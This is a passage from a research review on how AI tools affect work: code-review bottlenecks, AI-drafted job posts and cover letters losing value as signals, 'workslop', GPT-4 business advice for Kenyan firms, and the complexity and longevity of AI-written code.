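New reviewers are hard to find quickly, however, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. AI reviewers had not made up for the shortage by March 2026. Nearly 80% of firms had used them, but Pipeline Mag reports that they appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. The inflow of pull requests also keeps growing. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). A shortage of reviewers could therefore last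 years, even if it is temporary in principle.

A third possibility is that developers complete the same number of tasks as before, but each task is bigger. Chen and Stratton tested this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no evidence that the average predicted time changed. This counts against the idea, although the predictions could miss extra work that isn't recorded in the issue.

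The data in Chen and Stratton's August version end midway through the first half of 2026, and task size may also have changed since. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, reports that the share of individual users who submitted at least one request for work that would take a skilled person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold during that half-year.

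Finally, the gains may be late because firms have not yet reorganized around the tools. There is a precedent in American manufacturing, where McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used data from 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell at first after firms adopted AI and rose later, with the early losses concentrated in older businesses. Those firms adopted industrial AI along with robots and other changes to production, so software firms may not follow the same path.

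Some delay is likely in software too. Quartz (2026) points out that code written today may ship weeks or months later, and in Demirer and colleagues' data the effect of agents on releases grew gradually over 30 weeks. The larger estimate for resolved issues in November also fits this explanation, but better AI models could have produced it without any reorganization. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits declined and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This suggests the new model mattered more than practice with the tool.

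The eventual increase in finished work may depend on whether review speeds up. In Chen and Stratton's November simulation, software output is 57.8% higher by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% higher if it speeds up as fast as coding. Though these are model projections, they give firms a strong reason to shorten the review queue. Firms could write smaller changes and better tests so that people can check code faster, or they could let one AI model approve another's work. Woodruff warns that time to approval would fall either way, and that a firm might discover the difference between them only months later.

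## What happens to AI-assisted writing and advice once other people use it?

AI can save writers time but leave readers worse off. On online job platforms, it made job posts and applications quicker to write but less reliable as signs of an employer's seriousness or an applicant's effort, and hiring did not increase. Business advice from GPT-4 had no clear average effect on small firms in Kenya, and it seems to have hurt those that were already doing badly. Graded writing experiments such as Noy and Zhang's could not detect such effects, because nobody had to act on the press releases and emails that participants wrote.

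### Job posts

In June and July 2023, an online labour market offered a randomly chosen group of new employers a first draft of their job post, which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from the employer's one- or two-sentence description of the job. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports that employers who received the offer were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but made no more hires than the control group.

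An earlier draft of the paper, Wiles and Horton's *More, but Worse* (2024), gives enough detail to follow the posts through to hiring, though its estimates differ slightly from the current ones. The table converts the draft's estimates to rates per 1,000 employers, from a sample of about 182,000.

| Per 1,000 employers who began a job post | No AI offer | AI offer |
|---|---|---|
| Published the post | 248 | 304 |
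| Applications received | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Hired someone within 14 days | 48 | 48 |
| Applications per employer who hired | 84 | 109 |

The share of published posts that led to a hire fell from about 19% to 16%. One possible reason is that AI encouraged employers with little intention of hiring to post anyway. If none of the 56 extra posts led to a hire and the other 248 led to as many as before, there would still be 48 hires in total, so these counts alone don't show that AI made any post less likely to lead to a hire. But if five of the extra posts did lead to hires, AI must have reduced hires by five among the jobs that employers would have posted without it.

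Wiles and Horton argue that employers offered the AI were less interested in hiring and published less specific posts. These employers interviewed about 16% fewer applicants per post, which suggests the weaker interest. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* gives the example of an employer who needs a programmer who knows Python and Julia and has at least four years' experience. The AI might instead write a post seeking an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering. Most employers who used the AI published its draft without editing it.

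Jobseekers also lost a useful clue to how serious an employer was. Before AI, a long, detailed post usually meant the employer had spent time on it. When employers were offered AI drafts, the median post grew from 56 words to 88, while average writing time fell. According to MIT Sloan, the AI-drafted posts that employers spent the least time on attracted more applicants.

Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' losses per job post were six times the employers' time savings. Wiles suggests charging employers a small fee to use the AI, perhaps ten cents or a dollar, which might deter those who don't plan to hire.

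The AI offer brought some employers more applications, but not better matches. Posts by employers registered outside the main English-speaking countries received about 12% more applications with the offer, but the share of these employers' job offers that workers accepted fell from about 69% to 63%. Other employers saw no significant change in applications.

### Cover letters

Applicants soon had similar tools. In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a large platform for short remote jobs, introduced a button that writes an application from the job description and the worker's profile. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it.

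In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for small coding jobs on the platform from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score applications from 0 to 18, giving the most weight to signs that the worker had read and understood the job post. Near-copies of a worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring. Applications written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9, more than twice the average before ChatGPT.

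| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all applications | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | None |

The dollar figures are the price cuts that would improve a worker's chance of being chosen by the same amount. Prices in the sample ranged from $30 to $250, so before ChatGPT a tailored letter was worth a lot. The last row covers only hired workers and counts the jobs they completed with a five-star rating.

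A letter was useful to employers because it showed effort. Economists call this a *costly signal*, a sign people can believe because it takes more effort than some are willing to make. Before ChatGPT, workers averaged about a minute and a half reading a post and writing an application. When the same worker spent longer on an application, the letter tended to be more tailored, and workers who spent longer were more likely to do the job well.

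With the platform's AI tool, applications that took longer scored lower on average, a reversal of the earlier relationship. Time spent on the application still predicted a five-star job almost as well as before, but employers could no longer infer from the letter how long an applicant had spent.

These are comparisons over time, and Galdin and Silbert call the evidence suggestive. AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and who applied. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, they built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from letters. In this simulated extreme case, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulated change barely affected employers overall, because they paid lower wages to the less able workers they hired.

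Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers whose plan included the tool with those whose plan did not, and measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Access to the tool raised this overlap by 19%, and workers who had written more generic letters gained the most. Workers sent over 75% of the AI-assisted letters within a minute of clicking the button.

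Access to the AI writing tool may have raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, but this estimate isn't robust to plausible violations of the parallel-trends assumption. The evidence that employers read cover letters differently is clearer. After the launch, the association between tailoring a letter and getting a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%. It fell by about half among employers who had hired before and by just over a quarter among those who had not.

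Workers who didn't use the tool also lost out. The association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers also had reason to doubt any well-tailored letter, including those written without AI.

Employers relied more on workers' records instead, and the association between callbacks and the platform's reputation score rose by 22%. Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in overall hiring, job completion or pay over the following months, perhaps because these records made up for the less informative letters. Completion rates also barely changed in Galdin and Silbert's longer study, although AI could have helped weaker programmers finish their jobs, which would make some bad matches harder to detect.

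Relying more on past records favours people who already have them. Most applicants in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the platform. The problem may be worse for school leavers or college applicants, who don't have customer reviews to point to.

Writing assistance doesn't always make a text less informative. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) studied an earlier kind of tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. It helped jobseekers get hired, and the researchers found no evidence that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired. They suggest that clearer writing made it easier for employers to recognise ability. Employers can still learn about an applicant from a list of real projects after a tool corrects its grammar, but they may not be able to tell whether the applicant read the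 job post if a tool wrote an enthusiastic response to it.

### When texts become more alike

Using AI can improve individual texts but make a collection of them less useful. Suppose ten consultants each propose a way for a shop to win back customers. Without AI, their proposals earn an average grade of 6 out of 10, and all ten are different. With AI, the average grade rises to 7, but seven of the ten recommend a loyalty card, so the shop has four ideas to choose from instead of ten. If it has already tried a loyalty card, seven proposals are useless.

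Researchers have to compare the proposals with one another to detect this problem, because a grader who reads them one at a time can't see it. One method is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how closely the embeddings match. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common by this measure.

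Wiles and Horton measured how similar the job posts in their experiment were to one another. The average similarity between one post and all the others was 0.753 in the control group and 0.767 among employers who were offered AI help. The scores fell in a narrow range because even job posts for a web designer and a bookkeeper have a lot in common. The increase was about a tenth of the gap between the scores of the most unusual post and the most typical one.

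The AI group's posts drew 5% more applications on average, so each post seemed slightly better when judged on its own. But the posts were also more alike, which gave jobseekers less information for choosing between them. The experiment can't show how much of the fall in hires per post came from this similarity, because AI also changed which employers posted.

The cover letters show that AI doesn't make texts more alike in every respect. Galdin and Silbert found that tailoring scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6. Some workers used AI and others sent generic letters, so employers could still tell the letters apart, but the differences no longer helped them predict who would do the job well. The scores don't measure variety of wording or ideas, so two letters with the same score could be nearly identical or very different.

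How much variety is lost probably depends on what people give the model. The employers in the experiment typed only a sentence or two, so GPT-3.5 Turbo filled most of the post with text that could apply to many jobs. A newer model set up to collect project details from employers first might write more distinctive posts. Variety matters less for some texts. Safety instructions can be better when they all follow the same format, but a company asking for new product ideas wants them to differ.

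### "Workslop"

*Workslop* is a 2025 term for AI-generated work that looks finished but is unhelpful or wrong. For example, a manager might use AI to turn three rough notes into a six-page plan, leaving the team to discover that it contains no decisions.

The term "workslop" comes from researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. BetterUp describes an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025, though another BetterUp page gives the number as 1,004. About 40% of respondents believed they had received workslop in the past month, and on average people estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received.

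Respondents reported spending about two hours dealing with each case of workslop, according to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*. The researchers used such answers to estimate a cost of $186 per employee per month (Fortune, 2025).

The survey shows that many workers are annoyed by documents they believe came from AI, but the cost estimate is much less reliable. Recipients had to guess whether AI had written something. They may have blamed it for a bad report that a colleague wrote alone, and they probably overlooked good reports written with AI. They also had to remember how long each problem took to sort out. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged how AI affected even their own working time.

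The estimate also lacks a comparison with work before AI. Suppose an employee spends two hours a month repairing bad AI-written memos, but used to spend 90 minutes repairing bad human-written ones. AI has added only 30 minutes. If it also saved the writers three hours, the company has gained time overall, although the employee has lost some. A survey of recipients can't establish whether this is the case. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells services that it says help companies get more from AI.

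The burden on people who use AI-assisted work may still be large. Software platforms record each code review, and Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents. Few offices keep similar records for memos. Researchers could collect this data by randomly giving some writers AI, passing the documents to colleagues who need them for a real task, and measuring the colleagues' time and mistakes.

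In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without AI, then had employers and investors use the pitches to judge the writers' expertise. The researchers knew each writer's actual background, so they could check whether the judgements were accurate. In their theory, AI could make the judgements either more or less accurate. On average, readers learned less about the writers when the writers had access to AI. The writers were trying to impress strangers, so the loss could be smaller among colleagues who know one another and can ask questions.

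### Business advice in Kenya

Advice, unlike a memo, has no effect until someone carries it out. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI advice on 640 small-business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. A randomly chosen group received a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The researchers then surveyed everyone about revenue and profit four times over the next two months, and 97% answered all four surveys.

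The researchers combined revenue and profit into one index and measured effects in standard deviations. As they had planned, they also split the owners by how well their businesses were doing before the experiment.

| Owners | Effect of AI adviser (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | +3% to +4% |
| Below-median performance | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly −10% |
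| Above-median performance | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | About +15% |

The average effect could be zero, a small loss or a modest gain. The evidence of harm to weaker businesses is clearer than the evidence of benefit to stronger ones, since the interval for the stronger group's effect includes zero. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. This reverses the pattern in the early writing experiments and in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' shoe tasks, where less skilled people tended to gain the most.

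Weaker businesses used the adviser about as much as stronger ones. Among owners who asked it anything about their business, both groups asked roughly one question a week. The 2024 draft suggested that owners of weaker businesses asked about harder problems, such as how to rescue a shop that was losing money, while owners of stronger ones asked how to expand, but the evidence for that difference was fairly weak.

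The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the gap to which advice the owners chose to follow, not to differences in their questions or the answers they received. If that is right, an expert who graded the answers would have found little difference between the groups, although one group's businesses did better and the other's did worse.

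The researchers had instructed the adviser to offer three to five suggestions for each question, so owners had to choose. It might suggest that a shopkeeper with falling sales cut prices, advertise, or ask former customers why they left. Lower prices could help a shop with healthy margins but wipe out the profit of one that barely covers its costs. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the research team describes the owner's judgement as the key factor.

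The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned the adviser but not the owners' judgement. Owners of stronger businesses may also have had more cash to carry out the better suggestions, or been better able to recover from a bad one. Researchers could test the role of judgement by giving all owners the same adviser and randomly offering some of them an experienced person's help in choosing between its suggestions.

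The results also depend on the tool and the period. The adviser was GPT-4 with short instructions about Kenyan businesses, and the owners had only five minutes of online training. A current model that first asked about a shop's costs and savings might avoid some harmful suggestions. Two months is a short time to judge a business. An owner might abandon bad advice after a disappointing season, while an investment such as a second shop could reduce profit at first and raise it a year later.

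## Does adopting AI make software projects harder to maintain?

Adopting AI probably makes some software projects harder to maintain, but the evidence is mixed. In a randomized experiment, developers extended AI-assisted code about as easily as code written without AI. Most studies of open-source projects find that code becomes more complex after a project adopts AI, but estimates of the increase range from a few percent to more than 40%, partly because researchers measure complexity in different ways.

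### Taking over another developer's code

The most direct test of maintainability is to ask one developer to change another's code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Echoes of AI* between October 2024 and January 2025, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The participants worked on a recipe-search website written in about 2,500 lines of Java.

In the first phase, developers added a time condition to the recipe search. They produced 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. GitHub Copilot was the most common tool, followed by ChatGPT and Cursor. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI, but this comparison wasn't randomized, because the researchers let developers who preferred working with AI use it.

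In the randomized second phase, 75 new developers each received a stranger's first-phase solution and added a cost condition to it without using AI. Forty started from AI-assisted code and 35 from code written without AI.

| Second-phase result | AI-assisted starting code | Other starting code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
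| CodeHealth score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Code covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when code contains patterns that are hard to understand, such as a function with many branches. CodeScene, where Borg works, makes it.

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out an important one. The researchers had planned for 128 people in the second phase. The interval for time includes slowdowns of up to 38 minutes, or 22%. In the earlier break-even example, a 5% slowdown was enough to cancel the time saved. The times were also rough because about half of all participants took breaks or worked over several sittings, and the researchers mostly relied on those people's own estimates.

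Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase finished it, so the experiment may lack completion times for code so tangled that developers gave up. For 24 of the first-phase solutions, nobody completed an extension. These solutions had CodeHealth scores similar to the others', which is some evidence that tangled code didn't cause the dropout.

Code written with AI and code written without it led to different flaws when other developers extended it. Developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complicated function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for those who extended code written without AI. But they also removed such problems more often (20% against 9%), and they were less likely to pass long lists of loose numbers and text between functions. Borg and colleagues suggest that people using AI had split their code into fewer functions, so the next developer tended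 to add another branch to an existing one. A single extra branch causes little trouble, but the code might become hard to maintain after twenty features have been added this way.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

An experiment lasting a few hours can't show what happens as changes accumulate. Hao He and colleagues followed the 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, using monthly data from January 2024 to August 2025. To find a comparison group, they estimated how likely each project on GitHub was to adopt Cursor, given its age and activity over the previous six months. They matched each adopter with three projects in the same programming language that had a similar likelihood of adopting it. For example, a fast-growing Python project would be matched with other fast-growing Python projects rather than dormant ones.

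The researchers measured *cognitive complexity*, which is meant to reflect how hard code is to follow. A function with conditions nested inside loops scores higher than one that checks a single condition. They added up the scores across each project.

They ran the analysis with three versions of difference-in-differences. The main one uses projects that have not yet adopted Cursor to predict how each adopter would have developed without it. The second is an older method that can be biased when projects adopt at different times. The third estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters and averages the results.

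| Measure | Main method | Older method | Group-by-group method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | +17.8% | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Total complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (not significant) |

The main method showed a large but brief gain in output. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and at their peak, projects added nearly four times as many lines as expected. After two months there was no significant gain. But warnings and complexity stayed higher throughout the six months after adoption.

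Most of the new warnings seem to have been about style and tidiness. In a sample from the adopting projects, new warnings about naming rose from about 12 to 33 per project per month after adoption. Warnings about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7, and security warnings from 1.8 to 3.8. These are before-and-after averages, so they don't show how much of the rise Cursor caused.

The group-by-group method casts doubt on the quality results. He and colleagues point out that many of its groups have fewer than 100 projects, which makes its estimates less precise. But imprecision alone is not a good explanation for the gap, because the two methods' 95% intervals for complexity do not overlap. Judging by the reported standard errors, the interval is about −23% to +20% with this method and +27% to +57% with the main one. The group-by-group method also adjusts only for what was known about a project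 before adoption, while the main one adjusts for later changes too, such as growth in the number of lines. Statisticians disagree about when adjusting for later changes helps. He and colleagues also advise caution about the quality findings.

A follow-up study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), found a similar pattern in projects that received pull requests from autonomous agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. Most of these projects began receiving them in mid-2025. The study separated projects with no sign of earlier AI use from those that had already used an AI code editor.

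| Change after adopting agents | Agents were the first AI tool (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Total complexity | +35% | +43% |

The projects that had already used AI became more complex without producing significantly more. However, their complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agent may have contributed, such as the earlier AI editor or a major rewrite. Agarwal and colleagues describe these early differences as a concern for their study design.

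### Can extra complexity explain the later slowdown?

Complex code could be one reason the Cursor projects' output gain faded. This explanation is hard to test because complexity and output affect each other. A busy month before a release can add both lines of code and complexity. If the team then rests for a month, it would look as if the complexity had slowed the team down.

He and colleagues tried to separate the two with a panel model, which follows many projects over time. It relates the lines added in one month to complexity in the month before, while accounting for the project's size, its earlier output and whether it used Cursor. To keep events such as a busy release from distorting the estimate, the model uses only the part of complexity that is predictable from values two and three months earlier. This works only if those older values have no other connection to current output,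 which might not hold for a project whose developers were slowly losing interest.

In the model, complexity multiplies the next month's lines added by:

(complexity ÷ its earlier level)^−0.718

The coefficient in the paper's table implies that doubling complexity multiplies lines added by 2^−0.718, or about 0.61, a 39% drop. The paper's text gives the drop as 64.5%, which doesn't follow from that coefficient. Using Cursor multiplies lines added by about 2.84 when complexity stays the same.

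| Complexity compared with before | Effect of complexity on lines added | Combined with the effect of Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | × 1.00 | × 2.84 |
| 42% higher, as in the main estimate | × 0.78 | × 2.21 |
| Twice as high | × 0.61 | × 1.73 |
| 4.3 times as high | × 0.35 | × 1.00 |

Complexity rose by about 42%, but it would have had to more than quadruple to cancel the gain from Cursor. The researchers therefore conclude that technical debt alone is unlikely to explain why the gain vanished within two months.

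They suggest that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. The output gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which fits this explanation, although people may also edit their settings mainly in months when they are working a lot anyway. If many developers did stop, the fading gain is weak evidence of how productive a team would be if it kept using AI.

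A team might also write fewer lines for reasons other than difficulty, such as when a project is nearly finished or when the team is deleting redundant code. The model measures how much people wrote, not how long a given change took.

### More complex code, or just more code?

A bigger program usually has more branches and more warnings, even if each part is as good as before. For example, if a program has ten functions, each with a complexity of 5, and an agent adds three more like them, total complexity rises by 30%, but no function becomes harder to read.

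He and colleagues' main model controls for the number of lines in each project, but this may not fully remove the effect of growth. Their panel model also controls for newly added code and the previous month's level of warnings or complexity. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, which suggests that growth explains much of the increase in warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher than expected.

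The 9% measures only the immediate effect, because the panel model takes last month's complexity as given. That effect can build up. If half of any increase carried over to the next month, for example, an immediate effect of 9% would eventually reach about 19%. The 9% is therefore not a corrected version of the 41.6%.

Measuring complexity per function accounts for growth more directly. In *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) identified 1,888 projects that had adopted coding agents, dating adoption from when each project first saved an agent's configuration file. Their main analysis covers only the 603 with a real period before adoption, because projects that used an agent from the start have no earlier period for comparison.

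Cognitive complexity per function rose by about 11% in the Python projects. *Cyclomatic complexity*, an older measure that counts the possible paths through a piece of code, rose by 3% to 4% across all languages. The 11% increase is about a quarter of the one He and colleagues found for whole projects. Both figures could be right, because a project's total complexity also grows when developers add functions. But the two studies used different projects and tools, so the difference between the figures doesn't show how much of the increase came from added functions.

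Counting flaws per line of code can also mislead, because the rate can fall when the code grows, even if nobody fixes anything. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) looked for structural flaws in 151 Java projects, such as two components that each depend on the other. In the half-year after adoption, flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but the total number of flaws barely changed (+1.1%, not significant) while the amount of code grew by 12.8%.

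Flaws did not increase along with the code, which is a good sign. But the effect on the rate was still growing at the end of the six months, and structural problems may take longer to appear. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), which compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI, also found no decline in code quality, but it found no lasting gain in productivity either.

These studies suggest that code became somewhat more complex than its growth alone explains, at least in the kinds of projects He and Xu studied. The excess seems much smaller than the headline figure of 41.6%. None of the project studies measured how many extra hours of maintenance the extra complexity caused.

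### Who will maintain the code?

People still do most of the maintenance on AI-written code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) puts their share at about 83%, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that people make almost nine in ten of the later commits that modify agents' code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tests a separate question, whether agents struggle with such code.

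Open-source projects need a steady supply of new contributors. AI could reduce that supply by doing the simple tasks that beginners start with and by making code harder for them to understand. Xu, Cui and colleagues found no significant fall in the number of newcomers after projects adopted agents. Newcomers also settled in and stayed about as often as before. This held even in the groups of projects where functions had become more complex.

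*Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) found that newcomers' share of participation across 11,097 projects fell by 3.7 percentage points after agents arrived, but the total number of human contributors did not change significantly. Newcomers' share can fall even if they contribute as much as before. For example, if newcomers make 20 of a project's 100 contributions and agents then add 25 more, the newcomers' share drops from 20% to 16%.

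The larger burden may fall on the people who already know the code. Zhang and colleagues found that the depth of code review increased by 5.3%. Xu, Medappa and colleagues also found a heavier review load after the 2021 Copilot preview, when new code needed more rework. A project could keep attracting beginners while exhausting the few people who can check their work.

### How the results can fit together

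The experiment covered a single handover, so it would miss a small slowdown that compounds. If each AI-assisted feature made the next one just 1% slower to add, a 173-minute task would take less than two minutes longer, a difference no experiment of this size could detect. After 50 such features, the next one would take about 64% longer than it would have at the start (1.01^50 ≈ 1.64). Real teams would probably clean up the code before it got that bad, which would also take time.

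Everyone in the experiment also built the same feature, whereas in a real project AI can lead people to build features they would otherwise have skipped. Those features add code to maintain, but they also benefit users. A 30% rise in total complexity could be worthwhile if it came with 30% more useful features, but not if the same features simply took more code.

A few people can also have a large effect on a shared project. In the first phase of the experiment, the median developer with AI added fewer lines than the median developer without it (123 against 166). The average was higher with AI (643 against 216) because four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines. One of them added 10,788, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library. In the second phase, each participant inherited one person's code, so most never saw these very large solutions, whereas everyone on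 a real project has to work with the most prolific contributor's code.

The studies also covered different tools. The experiment's participants mostly used autocomplete and chat in late 2024, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The Cursor study covers a period when the editor was moving from suggesting edits to making them itself, and the later project studies cover agents that can submit whole pull requests. Newer models may write simpler code, but they can also write much more of it, so it is unclear whether the results would be better or worse with the tools of late 2026.

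Finally, teams may use the same tool differently. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the projects from the autonomous-agent study, comparing those that had files of shared instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards, with those that didn't. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without these files and 27% with them. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much without the files as with them.

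The files may not be the reason, because a team that writes down its coding standards is probably careful in other ways too. The Cursor study adds to the doubt, because complexity rose even though every adopter had a configuration file. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present their result as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by offering ready-made instruction files to a random half of projects about to adopt an agent.

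## How long do AI-written code and its flaws stay in a project?

Most AI-written code stays unchanged for at least several months after a project merges it. In a study of 215 open-source projects, about a fifth of the lines that AI agents added between December 2024 and July 2025 had changed by the end of 2025, compared with a quarter of the lines that people added. Most possible flaws in AI-written code disappear, but more than a fifth remain. Whether AI-written code lasts longer than human code depends on the tool and on how researchers measure it, and code that lasts longer is not necessarily better.

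### Following a flaw

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu and colleagues examined about 302,600 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. Each commit carried an explicit sign that GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin had helped write it, such as a line naming Claude as co-author.

The researchers ran static-analysis programs on each file just before and after the commit. They attributed a warning to the commit only if the warning was new and on a line the commit had changed. Suppose a file has a warning about an unused variable on line 40, and an AI commit adds three lines at the top. The warning moves to line 43, but the researchers match it to the old one and don't count it as new. If one of the added lines triggers a security warning, they attribute that warning to the AI.

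About 9% of the commits introduced a total of 484,366 new warnings. Most were *code smells*, patterns that make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily break it, such as an unused variable.

| Type of warning | Introduced by AI commits | Share | Compared with the number AI commits fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Slightly fewer |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | More |
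| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | About 1.5 times as many |

The researchers ran the same programs on the latest version of each project to see which warnings remained. They looked for the same type of warning in similar surrounding code, even if someone had renamed the file. Of the 464,900 warnings they could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version.

Some flaws lasted much longer than others. A maintainer of the document tool Stirling-PDF removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin's reference to a variable that didn't exist lasted 42 days. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, which could leave a program waiting forever. That request was still in the latest version of its project.

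About 21% of warnings less than three months old remained, compared with 23% of those more than nine months old. This suggests that many flaws disappear early and the rest can linger, although the older commits came from different projects and tools.

Some of the early fixes probably happened before the code was merged. The researchers measured time from the commit, and they searched every branch of a project, including drafts that may never have reached the main version. In the archiving tool ArchiveBox, for example, a commit responding to review comments fixed a flaw within hours. The 22.7% may therefore understate how many flaws last once a project has accepted the code. Deleting or rewriting a file also counts as resolving its warnings, even if nobody meant to fix them.

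The automatic checks also make errors. Two of the researchers inspected 99 warnings by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. In about 15% of cases, the program was wrong about whether the warning had survived.

The study has no human baseline. Liu and colleagues decided that they could not build a reliable one, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Their results therefore can't show whether AI-written code is worse than human-written code or whether its flaws last longer. The 22.7% survival rate for warnings in AI-written code would be good if 35% of warnings in human-written code survived under the same method, but bad if only 10% did.

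The lack of a baseline also makes it hard to interpret the study's finding that surviving warnings rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. AI commits grew rapidly over the same period, so the total would have risen even if AI-written code had been improving. Some of those commits also took the place of code that people would have written, which would have had its own flaws.

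### Survival analysis and the hazard ratio

Comparing how long code lasts is difficult because most of it is still unchanged when a study ends. A line merged in July and unchanged in December might last another week or another decade. Leaving out such lines would remove the most durable code and make the average lifetime look too short.

*Survival analysis*, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include lines of code that haven't changed by the end of a study. If a study ends in December and a line has gone five months without a change, the analysis records that the line lasted at least five months and assumes nothing about when it will change after that.

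The *hazard* is the rate at which lines that have lasted so far change. The *hazard ratio* is one group's hazard divided by another's. If 2% of the remaining human-written lines and 1.6% of the remaining AI-written lines change each week, the hazard ratio of AI-written to human-written lines is 0.8.

hazard ratio = 1.6% ÷ 2% = 0.8

At any moment, an AI-written line is 20% less likely to change than a human-written one, which is a hazard ratio of 0.8. A ratio above 1 would mean that AI-written lines tend to change sooner. At weekly rates of change of 1.6% for AI-written lines and 2% for human-written lines, about 66% of the AI-written lines and 59% of the human-written lines are still unchanged after 26 weeks (0.984^26 and 0.98^26).

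### Does AI-written code last longer?

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, January 2026), a survival analysis of 201 open-source projects, found that AI-written code lasted longer than human-written code. During the study, 53.9% of agent-written lines changed, compared with 69.3% of human-written lines, and agent-written lines changed at a 16% lower rate at any given time (hazard ratio 0.84). This contradicts the claim that AI-written code is "disposable", meaning that projects merge it quickly and soon replace it. Of the five agents studied, only Devin had a larger share of its lines changed (71.7%) than people did.

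However, that study tracked lines by their position in a file, and this method can count a line as changed when it has only moved. If someone adds a line at the top of a file, the old line 40 becomes line 41, and a program that checks line 40 finds different text.

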